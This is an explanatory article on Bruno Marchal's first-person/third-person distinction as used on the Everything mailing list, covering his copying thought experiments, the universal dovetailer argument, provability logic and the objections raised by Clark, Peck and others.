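# Bruno Marchal's 1p/3p distinction on the Everything-list

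## What "1p" and "3p" mean on the Everything-list

"1p" and "3p" stand for the first-person and third-person points of view. Members of the Everything-list, a public mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist, use the terms mostly to discuss thought experiments in which a machine copies a person. Bruno Marchal, a researcher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, gave them their particular meaning there. The first-person view is what someone could write in a diary that goes through the machine with them. The third-person view is what an observer outside the machine could write about the same events. Marchal's best-known claim is that the observer may be able to predict everything that happens in such an experiment, while the person being copied cannot predict what they will experience.

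### The list and Marchal's place on it

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who proposed the digital currency b-money later the same year, founded the list on 15 January 1998. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) opened the discussion by asking what the set of all possible universes is, what probabilities a person should assign to being in one of them rather than another, and why the future seems more random than the past. Dai also suggested reading Nick Bostrom on the doomsday argument, Jürgen Schmidhuber's computer-science account of the universe, and Max Tegmark's paper on whether a theory of everything is "merely the ultimate ensemble theory". The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* dates Dai's first thread, "basic questions", to four days after the list was founded, and Dai's last thread there to 2010.

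The difference between the two views is hard to avoid if every possible universe exists. Many of those universes would presumably contain someone with exactly the reader's memories, so a complete list of universes might not be enough for the reader to know what to expect next.

Marchal was writing to the list within a year of its founding. In January 1999, he told another member, James Higgo, in *RE: Amoeba croaks* that he had already described, in papers of 1988 and 1991, a thought experiment the list associated with Tegmark. He also credited the roboticist Hans Moravec with publishing the idea in 1988. That May, Higgo (1999) passed on a draft English introduction to Marchal's doctoral thesis in *RE: Marchal Thesis*. The thesis had won a research prize from *Le Monde*, as Marchal recounts in a memoir that Jones (2009) translated for the list in *Re: The Amoeba's Secret*. Marchal stayed on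 the list for two decades, but by April 2024 he was "taking a break", according to Standish (2024) in *Amoeba's Secret openly available under CC-BY license*.

### Comp and the substitution level

Marchal's argument starts from a hypothesis he calls comp, short for computationalism. He assumes comp without defending it and asks what follows. In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations* (2004), he defines comp as the conjunction of three claims.

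The "yes doctor" hypothesis is that, at some level of description, a surgeon could replace a person's parts with functionally correct digital ones without the person noticing any change in experience. Anyone who believes this should be willing to say yes to a doctor offering an artificial brain. Church's thesis, from the theory of computation, is that all universal digital machines can compute the same functions, so each can simulate any other exactly, though not necessarily at the same speed. Arithmetical realism is the view that statements such as "1+1=2" or "this program eventually stops" are true or false independently of anyone's thinking and of any physical universe. Marchal distinguishes this from the much stronger doctrine that only numbers exist.

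The level in the first claim is the substitution level. It could be the level of neurons, or molecules, or something far finer. Marchal (2000), in *UDA (Universal Dovetailer Argument)*, compressed the whole hypothesis into a line:

COMP = ∃n SURV-SUBST(n) + CT + AR

CT and AR are Church's thesis and arithmetical realism. The first term is the claim that "there exists a level n such that I survive a digital substitution made at level n", with n unspecified. Marchal does not fix what counts as the brain either. His "generalised brain" is whatever portion of the universe one must copy to reproduce a person's consciousness, and in 2004 he allowed that it might be the entire Milky Way. Comp is therefore compatible with the view that minds depend on bodies or surroundings, because the copy can include them. To contradict comp, a critic would have to find something that consciousness needs and that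 no digital machine can reproduce.

According to Marchal, comp also implies that nobody can know the right level, so the doctor can only bet on it. This is partly plausible, since a patient rebuilt too coarsely might still wake up and report that all is well, and the report would prove little. But the claim that comp itself rules out such knowledge needs a proof, and Schmidhuber, in *Re: on formally describable universes and measures*, asked Marchal for a pointer: "Not to its informal description, but to its proof." The thought experiments don't depend on that claim, only on the doctor having bet correctly.

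### The two diaries

In the simplest experiment, a machine in Brussels scans a traveller and destroys the body. The data go by radio to Helsinki, where a second machine rebuilds the traveller. Given comp and a good enough scan, the traveller survives. The traveller carries a diary, which is destroyed and rebuilt too. An observer who never enters the machine keeps another diary.

Marchal defines the first-person view as the content of the traveller's diary and the third-person view as the content of the observer's. In this first experiment, both diaries describe someone going from Brussels to Helsinki. The traveller writes "I" where the observer writes "he" or "she", but the pronouns refer to the same person. Their reference is less simple once there are copies, a difficulty that John Clark, a persistent critic on the list, would emphasize.

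Now suppose that the operators in Helsinki store the data for a year before they rebuild the traveller. The observer writes that the machine destroyed the traveller in Brussels, that no traveller existed for a year, and that the traveller then appeared in Helsinki. The traveller writes the same thing they would have written without the delay, "I was in Brussels, and now I am in Helsinki." Marchal stipulates that the reconstruction box has no window and that the traveller has no other outside clue, so the traveller's diary cannot record the delay. The two accounts therefore differ even before the thought experiment introduces copying.

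This is not very strange on its own. A patient waking from a general anaesthetic also cannot tell from memory how long the operation took, and both the patient and the traveller can look at a calendar. Marchal takes from the case a rule about expectation that he had stated in October 1999. Under this rule, a traveller who is certain of arriving when there is no delay must be equally certain when there is a finite delay. Marchal (1999), in *Re: Turing vs math*, adds that this holds whether or not the traveller knows about the delay.

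That last addition exposes a gap in the diary definition. A traveller who knows the plan could write "they are going to store me for a year" before stepping in, and the line would still be in the diary afterwards. Marchal draws a distinction that can close this gap, though he introduces it for a different purpose. He says that after a duplication, the copy in one city can have only an "intellectual (3-person) belief" that another copy exists elsewhere. The traveller's belief about the year is of the same kind, because it rests on the operators' word and not on anything the traveller lived through. The definition therefore works only if the diary is read as a record of what its owner experiences, excluding what the owner has only been told.

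Delay also differs from duplication in what the traveller can know. A delayed traveller can learn of the delay from a calendar, or from the operators beforehand. But when the machines rebuild one traveller in both Washington and Moscow, Marchal argues, the traveller can know the whole plan in advance and still be unable to say which city they will end up in. In *Re: Shadows and smeared selves*, a reply to a newcomer, Jeanne Houston, Marchal (2004) wrote that the views become "qualitatively different" only with two copies.

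### What the prefixes do

Marchal turned the two views into prefixes. A "1-" or "3-" in front of a property marks the view from which it holds. The copying experiment is 3-deterministic, since an outside observer who knows the plan can predict every step, but it also has 1-indeterminacy, since the traveller cannot predict the experience to come. The two terms are compatible because they describe different diaries. In 2000 Marchal also applied the prefixes to distance. Computations are "3-local" if distant events do not interfere with their results, yet a traveller's expectations are "1-non-local" because they depend on whether some distant machine will also rebuild the traveller.

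A traveller who cannot predict what comes next can still ask how likely each possible experience is. List members discuss this in terms of *measure*, a weight on experiences, histories or outcomes that they use like a probability. Calling the weight a measure assumes less than calling it a probability, and Marchal allowed in 2004 that it might turn out to be a degree of credibility. The weight is often assigned to an *observer-moment*, one momentary state of experience of one observer. Marchal called the observer-moment "the 1-person object" to which the indeterminacy applies. He added, tentatively, that under comp it seems to be a computational state together with all the computational histories that run through it.

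Marchal also describes a *first-person plural*, which refers to different people who are copied together. Suppose the machines copy a hundred people at once, and a hundred come out at each destination. The members of either group can compare notes, bet on where they will arrive next time, and work out whether the odds were fair. To them the uncertainty looks like a public fact about the world. Marchal points out that it looks that way only from inside each group, since an observer outside both still sees a deterministic process. Several copies of one person do not form a first-person plural, because they cannot compare notes from within a common view. In 2000 Marchal was calling the idea "first person of the plural", and he asked the list for better English.

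Levy (2005), in *Re: subjective reality*, quotes Marchal as saying that physics appears at "some first person (plural) level". On this view, the shared, repeatable observations that people ordinarily call objective are first-person plural rather than third-person.

George Levy, a regular correspondent, doubted that the division was sharp. Levy's *First, Third Person and Continuum* (2001) proposed a scale based on how closely an event is linked to the observer's survival. In Levy's example, a quantum coin has a one-half chance of triggering a visible spark next to an explosive, which is damp and has a one-half chance of going off if the spark occurs. For a bystander, a spark with no explosion has probability 0.25. The person sitting beside the explosive can observe only the outcomes they survive, which have a total probability of 0.75, so for them the probability is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33.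 Levy concluded that the spark is neither a first-person nor a third-person event but something in between. However, the calculation is ordinary conditioning on survival, and Marchal's terms classify descriptions rather than events. The diary test separates the two descriptions without a scale, because the bystander's diary can record any of the three outcomes, while the other person's can record only the two they survive.

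### How the notation developed

The abbreviations developed gradually. In May 1999 Marchal, in *Re: SSA*, was still spelling the terms out when he agreed with Russell Standish that another member, Jacques Mallah, had confused the "first and third person point of view". By 21 October he was using numbers, defining "i-POV" as the point of view of the ith person, with i equal to 1 or 3, and writing "1-POV", "3-POV" and "1-feeling". The 2004 paper uses "1-view" and "3-view". The shorter "1p" was in use by 13 January 2006, along with "1pp" for the first-person plural, in a message by Standish that still writes "3rd person" in full. No equally early use of "3p" has been found. Marchal later adopted the short form, writing "From the 1p view" in *Computational self-reference and the universal algorithm* (2019).

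The views can also nest, as when an outsider describes someone's first-person view. This could be labelled a "3-1 view", but in 2005 and 2006 Marchal was describing it in words. In the passage Levy quotes, he wrote that cognitive science needs "some third person discourse on the first person discourses". (Levy wanted the first person to be the foundation instead.) For example, "each copy will feel that it is in one city" describes two first-person views, and an outsider can assert it without having either. Marchal (2006), in *Re: Are First Person prime?*, warned against concluding from such a description that somebody has both experiences at once. He called this mistake the "Chalmers delusion", after the philosopher David Chalmers, and said that it would require a kind of first-person telepathy.

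### Everett's and Tegmark's versions

Marchal told Houston that his distinction was "akin to" the one between subjective and objective in the work of Hugh Everett, the physicist behind the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Everett dropped the postulate that a measurement makes the quantum state jump at random, so the state evolves deterministically. *For John Clark* (Resch 2013) quotes Everett's description of the jump as "a deduction of what will appear to be the case for observers". In both theories, a process that is deterministic from the outside appears random from the inside. But Everett starts with quantum mechanics, which includes a rule for calculating the odds, while Marchal starts with comp and a copying machine and has to find the odds.

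Tegmark contrasts a bird, who surveys a whole mathematical structure from outside, with a frog who lives in it. In *Re: Paper+Exercises+Naming Issue*, Standish (2006) matched the list's third person to the bird, and both the first person and the first-person plural to the frog. Two or more observers can agree on everything in the plural view, whereas the singular view includes matters that are necessarily subjective. Standish's example is quantum immortality, the idea that one never experiences one's own death because some branch always continues. Standish admitted that calling the bird's view a viewpoint is a stretch, since any actual observer has to be inside the multiverse.

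This shows that "third person" has a weaker and a stronger sense. Marchal's observer, who keeps the diary, stands in a laboratory outside the copying machine but inside the universe, and so does not have the bird's view. If the universe branches, the observer branches with it. The observer's notes are third-person relative to the teleportation, but once colleagues have agreed on them, they are first-person plural relative to Everett's multiverse.

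### A narrower test than the usual contrast

Philosophers usually use "first-person view" more broadly, to mean experience itself as opposed to facts anyone can check. An example is what pain or seeing red is like for the person experiencing it. *first third*, an essay on Chalmers's website, distinguishes the first-person view by its "air of mystery" and finds no deep metaphysical difficulty in the third-person view.

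A reader can follow the delayed teleportation without any theory of what experience is, because the diary test concerns only which sentences end up in which notebook, and anyone can settle that afterwards by reading both. The writer need not be human. In October 1999 Marchal invited doubtful readers to imagine the reports of "the average robot" in place of their own. But the argument has already made an assumption about experience through comp, namely that the rebuilt traveller is aware of no change. Someone who believes that the machine in Helsinki produces only a convincing replica will agree about every word in both diaries but deny that the second half of the traveller's diary records the traveller's experience.

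Marchal also had a second, more technical account of the first person, and "1p" can refer to it in the later messages. Marchal (1999), in *Re: Who is the subject?*, considers a machine that proves statements about its own program. He says this is only "third-person self-reference", because the machine treats itself as one more object. To define a subject, he borrows a definition of knowledge from Plato's *Theaetetus*, under which someone knows a statement if they can justify it and it is true. He then argues that a subject defined this way can't be an object for itself. The 2019 remark about "the 1p view" is part of this logical project and doesn't involve a diary.

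## Marchal's argument from copying a person to the laws of physics

Marchal's main claim is that if comp is true, the laws of physics must follow from a theory of what machines can expect to experience. He calls this the "reversal" because it makes physics a branch of psychology, whereas most scientists expect psychology to depend on physics. The argument begins with a traveller whom machines rebuild in two cities and ends with a program that runs every other program.

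### Washington and Moscow

The duplication experiment is the same as the trip to Helsinki, except that the machine in Brussels sends the data to both Washington and Moscow, and a machine in each city rebuilds the traveller. The traveller knows the plan and, before stepping in, has to write in their diary where they will find themselves afterwards.

In a 2001 reply to Schmidhuber, Marchal went through the possible answers. If the traveller writes "Washington" or "Moscow", the copy in the other city will find that the prediction was wrong. "Both" fails too, because each copy will see only one city and record only that one in its diary. "Nowhere" would mean that the traveller expects to die, which contradicts comp. The traveller can safely predict only that it will be one city or the other, and Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy.

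Besides comp, this conclusion requires that survival in Moscow not depend on what happens in Washington. In his January 2000 version, Marchal imagines a machine rebuilding the traveller at one edge of the galaxy while a star explodes at the opposite edge. The explosion is too far away to affect whether the traveller survives, and he reasons that a second rebuilding at the same distance can't affect it either. Marchal also counts a prediction as wrong if either copy finds it wrong, a rule that critics such as Clark dispute.

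### Ten duplications in a row

Suppose that both copies return to Brussels and repeat the trip, and that all the resulting copies do the same until there have been ten rounds. There are then 2^10, or 1,024, travellers, each with a different sequence of ten cities in their diary. The number of diaries that record each city exactly five times is

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

or about 25% of the total. Another 420 diaries record one city six times and the other four times. Only one diary contains nothing but Washington, and only one contains nothing but Moscow. With many more rounds, as Marchal pointed out in 2011, most of the sequences are incompressible, meaning that no program much shorter than the sequence can produce it. Most of the travellers would therefore find no pattern in where they had been.

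An outside observer can check all these numbers, and none of them is a probability yet. To conclude that the traveller has a 25% chance of an even split, one has to assume that every diary has the same weight. Suppose instead that Washington has weight *w* in each round and Moscow has 1 − *w*. The total weight of the 252 even diaries is then

252 × *w*^5 × (1 − *w*)^5

This is about 0.25 if *w* is 1/2, but only about 0.0015 if *w* is 9/10. In the second case, 93% of the weight belongs to the 56 diaries that record Washington at least eight times. The diaries are the same in both cases. The claim that most travellers will see a roughly even split can't settle the value of *w*, because "most" here already counts every traveller equally.

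Marchal justifies equal weights by symmetry. Swapping the two cities would make no noticeable difference to the traveller, so in 2004 he called a probability of 1/2 "reasonable", while adding that he adopted it only to simplify the presentation. McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, consider the same kind of repeated copying and find that physics can't determine the weights, because an outside observer sees 2^n people after *n* rounds and no fact about which outcome "actually happened". Symmetry can't always determine them either. *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) gives the example of infinitely many copies, each very slightly different from the one before. Their weights can't all be equal, because then they couldn't add up to one.

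### From two copies to every program

In the next steps of the 2004 version, Marchal changes the experiment one feature at a time and argues that the weights stay the same. These steps don't depend on the weights being 1/2.

Marchal first has the machine in Moscow wait a year before it rebuilds the traveller. The traveller can't experience the delay, so he concludes that Washington and Moscow keep the weights they had when the machines worked simultaneously. This conclusion needs the further assumption that the weights depend only on what the copies experience, not on when they experience it.

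Next, the machine in Brussels scans the traveller without destroying the body, and another machine builds a copy in Amsterdam. Marchal treats staying in Brussels as equivalent to being destroyed and immediately rebuilt there. The experiment is then another duplication with unequal delays, so if each city had a weight of 1/2 before, it must have the same weight here. He admits that this is counterintuitive, since the person in Brussels seems only to have had a picture taken. The step excludes theories of identity on which the traveller is whichever later person is physically closest to the original. It also shows why no such experiment could prove comp. If the traveller had been certain of staying in Brussels, the copy in Amsterdam would consider that prediction wrong but could never convince the person still in Brussels.

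Marchal then replaces the cities with simulations. If a computer simulates Moscow in enough detail and rebuilds the traveller inside the simulation, the traveller can't tell it from the real city, at least for some finite time. This assumes that a computer can approximate both the traveller's brain and their surroundings. As with the delay, Marchal infers that a difference the traveller can't detect doesn't change the weights.

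These results prepare for the *universal dovetailer*, a program that runs every possible program by alternating between them. It has to alternate because some programs never stop, and no general method can identify these in advance. To see why, suppose that a method could list exactly the programs that always return an answer, as P1, P2, P3 and so on. Now write a program that takes a number *n*, runs P*n* on *n*, and adds 1 to the result. This program always returns an answer, so it must be on the list, say as P*k*. But when given *k*, it would have to return a number one greater than itself, which is impossible. Standish (2016), in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, describes the dovetailer as running the first step of the first program, then the first step of the second, then the second step of the first, and gradually adding new programs.

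Suppose that someone runs this program forever, and that you are about to drop a pen. According to comp, some computer could be in your present state, so the dovetailer will reach that state infinitely often. Each time, it then computes a continuation. These continuations are like copies of you that machines have rebuilt in simulated surroundings after various delays, and Marchal has already argued that neither the simulation nor the delay matters. So what you should expect to see depends on all the continuations together. The pen falls in some of them, but in others it rises and turns into a flying pig, an example from Marchal's *The Amoeba's Secret* (2023). If physics is the science of predicting what happens to the pen, it has to consist of a measure on these continuations.

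This step assumes that the universe is large enough and lasts long enough to run the dovetailer. Marchal calls such a universe *robust*. Standish observes that existing computers could run the program but would complete only a short initial part. If the universe ends before the dovetailer reaches any conscious states, the argument does not undermine ordinary physics.

### Removing the physical universe

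Marchal's last step is meant to rule out this way of avoiding his conclusion. He argues that comp is incompatible with the view that consciousness depends on physical activity, so the size of the physical universe can't matter. He published an argument for the incompatibility in 1988, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin independently published a similar one in 1989.

Standish summarises Maudlin's version. A machine called Klara performs a computation that, according to computationalism, is conscious. A second machine, Olympia, only replays a recording of Klara's states. Olympia seems too simple to be conscious, and it would continue the recording even if something changed and a different response were needed. Maudlin therefore attaches a copy of Klara to every stage of the recording, ready to take over if the state differs from the expected one. The state never differs, so the copies do nothing,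 but Olympia can now respond correctly to any change, just as Klara could. If that ability is what separates a conscious computation from a replay, connecting idle machinery has made Olympia conscious without altering any of the physical activity.

Marchal's own version, the "movie graph" argument, uses a film of an artificial brain. He projects the film back onto the brain to trigger components whose connections he has cut, then removes the rest of the apparatus piece by piece. In *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal admits that he is no longer satisfied with his presentation and finds Maudlin's better in some respects. Maudlin kept materialism and rejected computationalism, whereas Marchal did the reverse.

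Both versions rely on the intuitions that idle parts can't make a difference to consciousness and that a replay is not conscious. Standish reports the philosopher Colin Klein's objection that Olympia is given its answer from outside and so isn't the kind of computation on which consciousness would depend. Standish adds that if the many-worlds interpretation is true, the extra Klaras are not idle, because they take over in other branches, where the states differ. He does not think this saves materialism, because a multiverse that contains all those branches is already robust, and the argument from the dovetailer applies to it. If Marchal is right to remove the physical universe, the dovetailer no longer has to run anywhere, because under arithmetical realism the facts about which states each program reaches are enough.

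The January 2000 version divides the argument into 15 steps and starts with extra assumptions that Marchal later drops, such as that the relevant brain is the one in the skull. He told readers who found the reversal absurd that they were free to treat the proof as a refutation of comp, as a list member named Gilles Henri did. Marchal had once considered that reading himself. He called the two arguments "paradoxes" in his thesis, but explained that this was only the more diplomatic word (Marchal 2015). Either reading is possible because the argument goes from comp to the reversal without establishing that comp is true. The argument also suggests a test, since comp would be false if the physics it implies differed from the physics we observe.

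### One Washington and nine Moscows

Such a test requires the actual weights. Marchal explained the difficulty in January 2000 with another version of the copying experiment. Computers rebuild the traveller in ten simulations, one of Washington and nine of Moscow. He chose simulations so that the nine Moscows could be identical in every detail the traveller experiences.

Counting copies gives Moscow a probability of 9/10, while counting distinguishable experiences gives it 1/2, because the nine travellers in Moscow write identical diaries. Marchal has argued throughout that differences the traveller can't detect should not affect the probabilities, which favours the second count.

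Once the dovetailer is running, the second rule implies that everyone should expect white noise at every moment. Suppose that a brain has *n* inputs, each of which can be on or off. The dovetailer produces all 2^n possible patterns for the next moment, and if repetitions don't count, each pattern has the same weight. Even a picture made of 100 black or white dots has about 10^30 possible patterns, and nearly all of them look like television static. Since we don't experience constant white noise, Marchal concluded that either comp or the rule is false.

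Going back to counting copies is also difficult, because the dovetailer reaches every state infinitely often, so there is no nine-to-one ratio to find. Counting the copies it makes in its first million steps, then its first billion, to see whether the ratio converges would give an answer that depends on the order in which the dovetailer works. Marchal's argument about delays implies that this order can't matter.

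Others have also disagreed about the finite case. Nick Bostrom argues in *Quantity of experience* that two brains in identical states have two experiences, which would support counting copies, and in 2008 Marchal accepted this defence as valid for someone who starts from physicalism. Mitra (2010), in *Entangled states considered as physical representations of classical algorithms*, considers one simulated white room and two identical black ones. Counting copies gives the black room a probability of 2/3. Mitra then replaces one of the black room's processors with a dummy that only copies the other processor. The dummy computes nothing, so the probability should fall to 1/2, but the dummy goes through the same states as the processor it replaced, which is the same problem that Olympia raises.

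Marchal responded by putting the weights on whole computational histories instead of momentary states. He argued that only countably many histories stop, while at least as many continue forever as there are real numbers, so the ones that stop should have no weight. He called the result "immortality with a revenge". However, a countable set can have positive weight, or even all the weight, unless one also assumes that each individual history has zero weight.

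There is a further problem if people can forget. Two histories that began differently can arrive at the same state, and it is then unclear whether to count one or two. Marchal thought that the answer might also depend on the universal distribution, which gives more weight to what short programs produce. Schmidhuber had proposed using it directly, but Marchal objected that this works only if one's generalised brain is the entire universe. He tried to combine the two ideas in a formula for the probability of Washington, given the traveller's present state X:

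P(W) = P(W in y / conditioned by X :: UP(a little program is an origin of X))

Here y is a possible infinite computation that passes through X, and UP is the universal distribution. The formula has no definite meaning yet, because Marchal left the symbol "::" undefined and wrote that he had never been able to define it. He saw almost the entire list as a search for this relation, and for a good use of both ASSA and RSSA, two rival rules for weighting observer-moments. He himself decided to stop looking for the probabilities by intuition and turn to mathematical logic.

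### Proving and knowing

The logic develops Marchal's second account of the first person, which is based on a machine that proves statements about itself. The machine proves statements of arithmetic and can reason about its own proofs by coding them as numbers. Marchal writes B*p* for "the machine proves *p*", which is the machine's third-person description of itself. He writes "B*p* and *p*" for the first person, which is the knower from the *Theaetetus*.

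If the machine proves only true statements, these two descriptions apply to exactly the same statements. The machine nevertheless can't prove that they do. To see this, let *p* be the contradiction 0 = 1. The equivalence is then

B(0 = 1) if and only if (B(0 = 1) and 0 = 1)

The machine can prove that the right-hand side is false, since 0 is not 1. If it could also prove the equivalence, it could conclude that the left-hand side is false, and so that it never proves 0 = 1. It would then have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says no consistent machine of this kind can do. So it can't prove the equivalence either. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem extends the result beyond contradictions, showing that the machine can prove the equivalence for a given *p* only if it can prove *p* itself.

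In 1976 the logician Robert Solovay found complete sets of rules for two systems, G and G*. G contains the general principles that such a machine can prove about its own provability, and G* contains all those that are true of it. The equivalence of proving and knowing is in G* but not in G. Marchal adds that the machine can't even define its own knowledge in its own language, because that would require defining truth, which Alfred Tarski showed to be impossible. He suggests this might explain why people hesitate to accept an artificial brain, since the knower can't identify itself with any machine it could describe.

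This makes precise the idea of two descriptions that agree from the outside but not from the inside. It is less clear that the two diaries differ in this way, because nothing in the copying experiment implies that having an experience consists of proving something that is true. Marchal argues that anyone who rejects the definition must claim to be able to tell waking from dreaming. But one can reject it for other reasons, such as that a well-justified belief can be true only by luck.

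### The link to quantum logic

To get from knowledge to physics, Marchal looks for a logic of predictions that have probability one. A prediction has probability one if it holds in every continuation and there is at least one continuation. He expresses this as "B*p* and *p* is consistent", meaning that the machine proves *p* and does not prove its negation. He then restricts the basic statements to those of the form "there is a number that passes this mechanical check", such as "this program eventually stops", because these correspond to the states that the dovetailer reaches.

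The resulting logic contains the principle

*p* → □◇*p*

for these basic statements. Here □ means "it is certain that", and ◇*p* means that *p*'s negation is not certain. Robert Goldblatt had shown in 1974 that a standard modal logic with this principle can represent a minimal quantum logic. Quantum logic is a set of rules for combining yes-or-no statements about quantum measurements, in which "and" and "or" don't obey all the usual laws. By applying Goldblatt's translation in reverse, Marchal obtained three "arithmetical quantum logics". One comes from "B*p* and *p*", one from "B*p* and *p* is consistent", and one from all three conditions together.

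The shared principle is a real similarity, but it falls far short of quantum mechanics. Marchal nicknamed it the "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation", although it contains no time, energy or wave function. Goldblatt's theorem concerns a logic in which the principle holds for every statement and anything provable is also certain. In Marchal's logics, the principle is guaranteed only for the basic statements, and the rule about provable statements may fail. In 2004 he did not know whether his logics had the lattice structure that physicists expect of quantum logic, or whether they violated Bell's inequalities, the limits on correlations that quantum experiments exceed. It was a conjecture that his logics could define a quantum computer.

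Even a perfect match would give only the logic of certainty (probability one), not probabilities such as 1/2 or 9/10. In 2000 Marchal wrote that if quantum mechanics is correct, comp implies it "non constructively". That is, if both are true, quantum mechanics must be derivable from comp, but his argument doesn't provide the derivation. In a message quoted by Thrift (2019) in *subjective experience*, he was still offering "three candidates" for the logic of probability one. Anything further depended on whether that logic met a technical condition that Marchal attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann.

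## The dispute over whether a copied person has anything to be uncertain about

Marchal's argument depends on the traveller being uncertain about which city they will see. John Clark attacked this step in messages to the list from at least 2013 to 2019, and another member, Chris Peck, attacked it for a different reason. Much of the quarrel ran together three claims:

- No prediction that names a single city can be right for both copies.
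- The traveller is uncertain, before the copying, about what they will see.
- The probability of each city is 1/2.

Clark and Peck both accepted that each copy sees only one city, which implies that a prediction naming one city will be wrong for at least one copy. They denied that this makes the traveller uncertain.

### Clark's objection

Clark's objections to Marchal's pronouns rest on a serious argument, though they can look like quibbling. When Marchal wrote that he would be certain to taste coffee but couldn't be sure whether it would be Russian or American, Clark counted five uses of "I" in the sentence. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a sleeping traveller is flown to Washington or Moscow. The traveller doesn't know beforehand where they will wake up, but the next day they can say what the right answer would have been. If the traveller is instead duplicated, with one copy waking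 in each city, nobody can say even afterwards which answer was right. One copy says Washington and the other says Moscow, both have the same claim to be the person who made the prediction, and no further fact could decide between them. On this argument, the traveller's inability to answer beforehand was not ignorance, because the question has no answer even when all the facts are known.

Clark also posed a dilemma about "the Helsinki man", the traveller in Marchal's later versions, which start in Helsinki instead of Brussels. If the phrase means anyone who remembers being in Helsinki yesterday, two people fit it, so the Helsinki man will see both Washington and Moscow. If it means the man as he was yesterday, nobody fits it today, so he will see neither. Clark argued that the traveller can correctly predict that the Washington man will see only Washington, the Moscow man will see only Moscow,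 and both will have first-person experiences, and he asked Marchal what this prediction had left out.

Marchal answered that it leaves out the next entry in the traveller's diary. He argued in 2014 that nobody needs to know who they are in order to open a door, recognise a city and write down its name. "Washington or Moscow" and Clark's prediction both pass Marchal's test that a prediction must be right for both copies, so his reason for rejecting Clark's must be that it gives only the outsider's "3-1 view". He had explained this by giving "Washington and Moscow" a probability of 1 if the names stand for places where the traveller will survive, and 0 if they stand for what the traveller will find behind the door. Clark could accept both numbers and still ask what remained to be predicted.

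### The cup of coffee

In July 2015 Marchal tried a simpler prediction, asking how likely the traveller is to get a cup of coffee if both copies will be given one. Clark guessed that the probability was 1, but found the experiment dull. If everyone gets coffee, he said, it doesn't matter whom "you" refers to. Marchal replied that the same reasoning applies to seeing exactly one city, since this also happens to both copies. The traveller can therefore be certain of seeing exactly one city without being able to say which.

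Clark's answer is better than it may seem. Suppose a woman with two brothers says, "My brother lives in Leeds." If both do, it hardly matters which one she means. But if she says, "My brother is a dentist," and only one is, her listeners can know everything about both brothers and still be unable to call the sentence true or false. The coffee example shows that a prediction about "you" can be correct even when "you" doesn't refer to one particular person, which answers Clark's broader charge that such predictions are gibberish. But it doesn't show that "Which city will you see?" has an answer that the traveller doesn't know.

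Marchal's logic of certainty has the same limitation. In it, "Washington" is not certain because one continuation is in Moscow, but this only restates the claim that no single city is right for both copies. Ordinary uncertainty requires that one of the possibilities is true and that the traveller doesn't know which.

### Peck's objection

Peck was willing to let "I" refer to the traveller but argued that comp itself rules out the uncertainty. In the thread that Resch started in October 2013, Peck argued that under comp the traveller must believe they will survive as both copies. Expecting to be "one or the other" suggests that only one copy will really be the traveller, and expecting to be neither means expecting to die. A consistent believer in comp should therefore give both outcomes a probability of one and know that "there was nothing else to know". Peck called the 50/50 prediction "a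 little bit silly".

Peck cited the philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse* (2003), which makes this argument about Everett's many worlds. An observer who is about to measure a particle's spin knows that she will see "up" and that she will see "down". She should expect to see each result, but not to see both together. The options Marchal considered in 2001 and the similar list he offered Clark in 2019 both omit this answer, so ruling out the other options does not establish "one city or the other".

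Resch replied that any copy who had bet on having all the experiences would find that they had lost. This counts against predicting "both at once" but not against predicting "each". He also argued that a traveller could make many trips without being able to tell a machine that picks one city at random from a machine that always sends copies to both. That is a good reason to expect the copies' diaries to look random. But Peck's argument is about a traveller who has read the machine's manual and so knows which kind it is.

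Quentin Anciaux, another member, objected that physics needs probabilities that differ between outcomes, so anyone who predicts "up" and "down" with 100% each has refuted their own theory. On Greaves's view, the numbers can measure how much a person cares about each of their futures and need not measure uncertainty. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) treats the uncertainty view and Greaves's view as the two main proposals for Everettian probability, and finds Greaves's criticisms of the uncertainty view fairly persuasive. Applied to Marchal's traveller, Greaves's view would allow a weight of 1/2 without any uncertainty. A traveller packing one suitcase, which the machines will also copy, might give equal weight to the comfort of the copy in Moscow and the copy in Washington while knowing exactly what will happen to both.

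In February 2014 Peck added that the right probabilities seemed to depend on one's criterion of personal identity. Marchal answered that the uncertainty is the same under every theory of identity that allows a person to survive with a digital brain. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, by the physicists Caroline Jones and Markus Müller (2024), describes two theories that suggest otherwise, though both allow the traveller to survive. The philosopher Theodore Sider holds that a person is a momentary stage, and that "I will see Washington" means that some suitably related later stage will see it. The traveller can then truly say "I will see Washington" and "I will see Moscow", but not "I will see both", which is Peck's position. This leaves them nothing to be uncertain about. For David Lewis, a person is a whole life stretched out in time, so two people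 share one body until the copying, and the traveller can be uncertain which of the two they are.

Brent Meeker went further, arguing that "a person" is only a useful model, and that it stops being useful once there is duplication, whether by Everett's branching or by Marchal's teleporter. Resch had described an AI in a simulation that splits in two eight times, with a ball turning red in one half and blue in the other. Meeker objected that "the AI" is as ambiguous as "you". Resch asked what model should replace "a person". Marchal thought personal identity was a distraction, because his argument needs only the belief that one survives.

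### Everett and the quarrel over Sean Carroll

Clark accepted Everett's theory, and his opponents thought this was inconsistent. In 2013 Clark granted that he wouldn't know what he was going to see next in Marchal's experiment, in Everett's theory or in classical physics, and added, "So what?" Resch and Marchal told him to go on to the next step.

*Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA* (Resch, 2019) revived the argument by transcribing part of an interview with Carroll, a physicist who defends many worlds. "Step 3" is the duplication in Washington and Moscow. Carroll says that someone who knew the universe's wave function and had unlimited computing power could predict every branch, and yet "you can't predict what will happen to you". Clark, who had read Carroll's book, denied that Carroll accepted the step. He said that Carroll explains at length what "you" means when there are several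 copies, and that Marchal never does. Resch reminded Clark that six years earlier he had agreed with the example of the splitting AI, but Clark said he didn't know what Resch was referring to.

The interview partly supports Resch, because Carroll describes a predictable universe in which individual experience is unpredictable. But the passage Resch transcribed is about quantum branching. In it, Carroll doesn't mention copying machines or comp, or say whether the uncertainty begins before the split or only after it.

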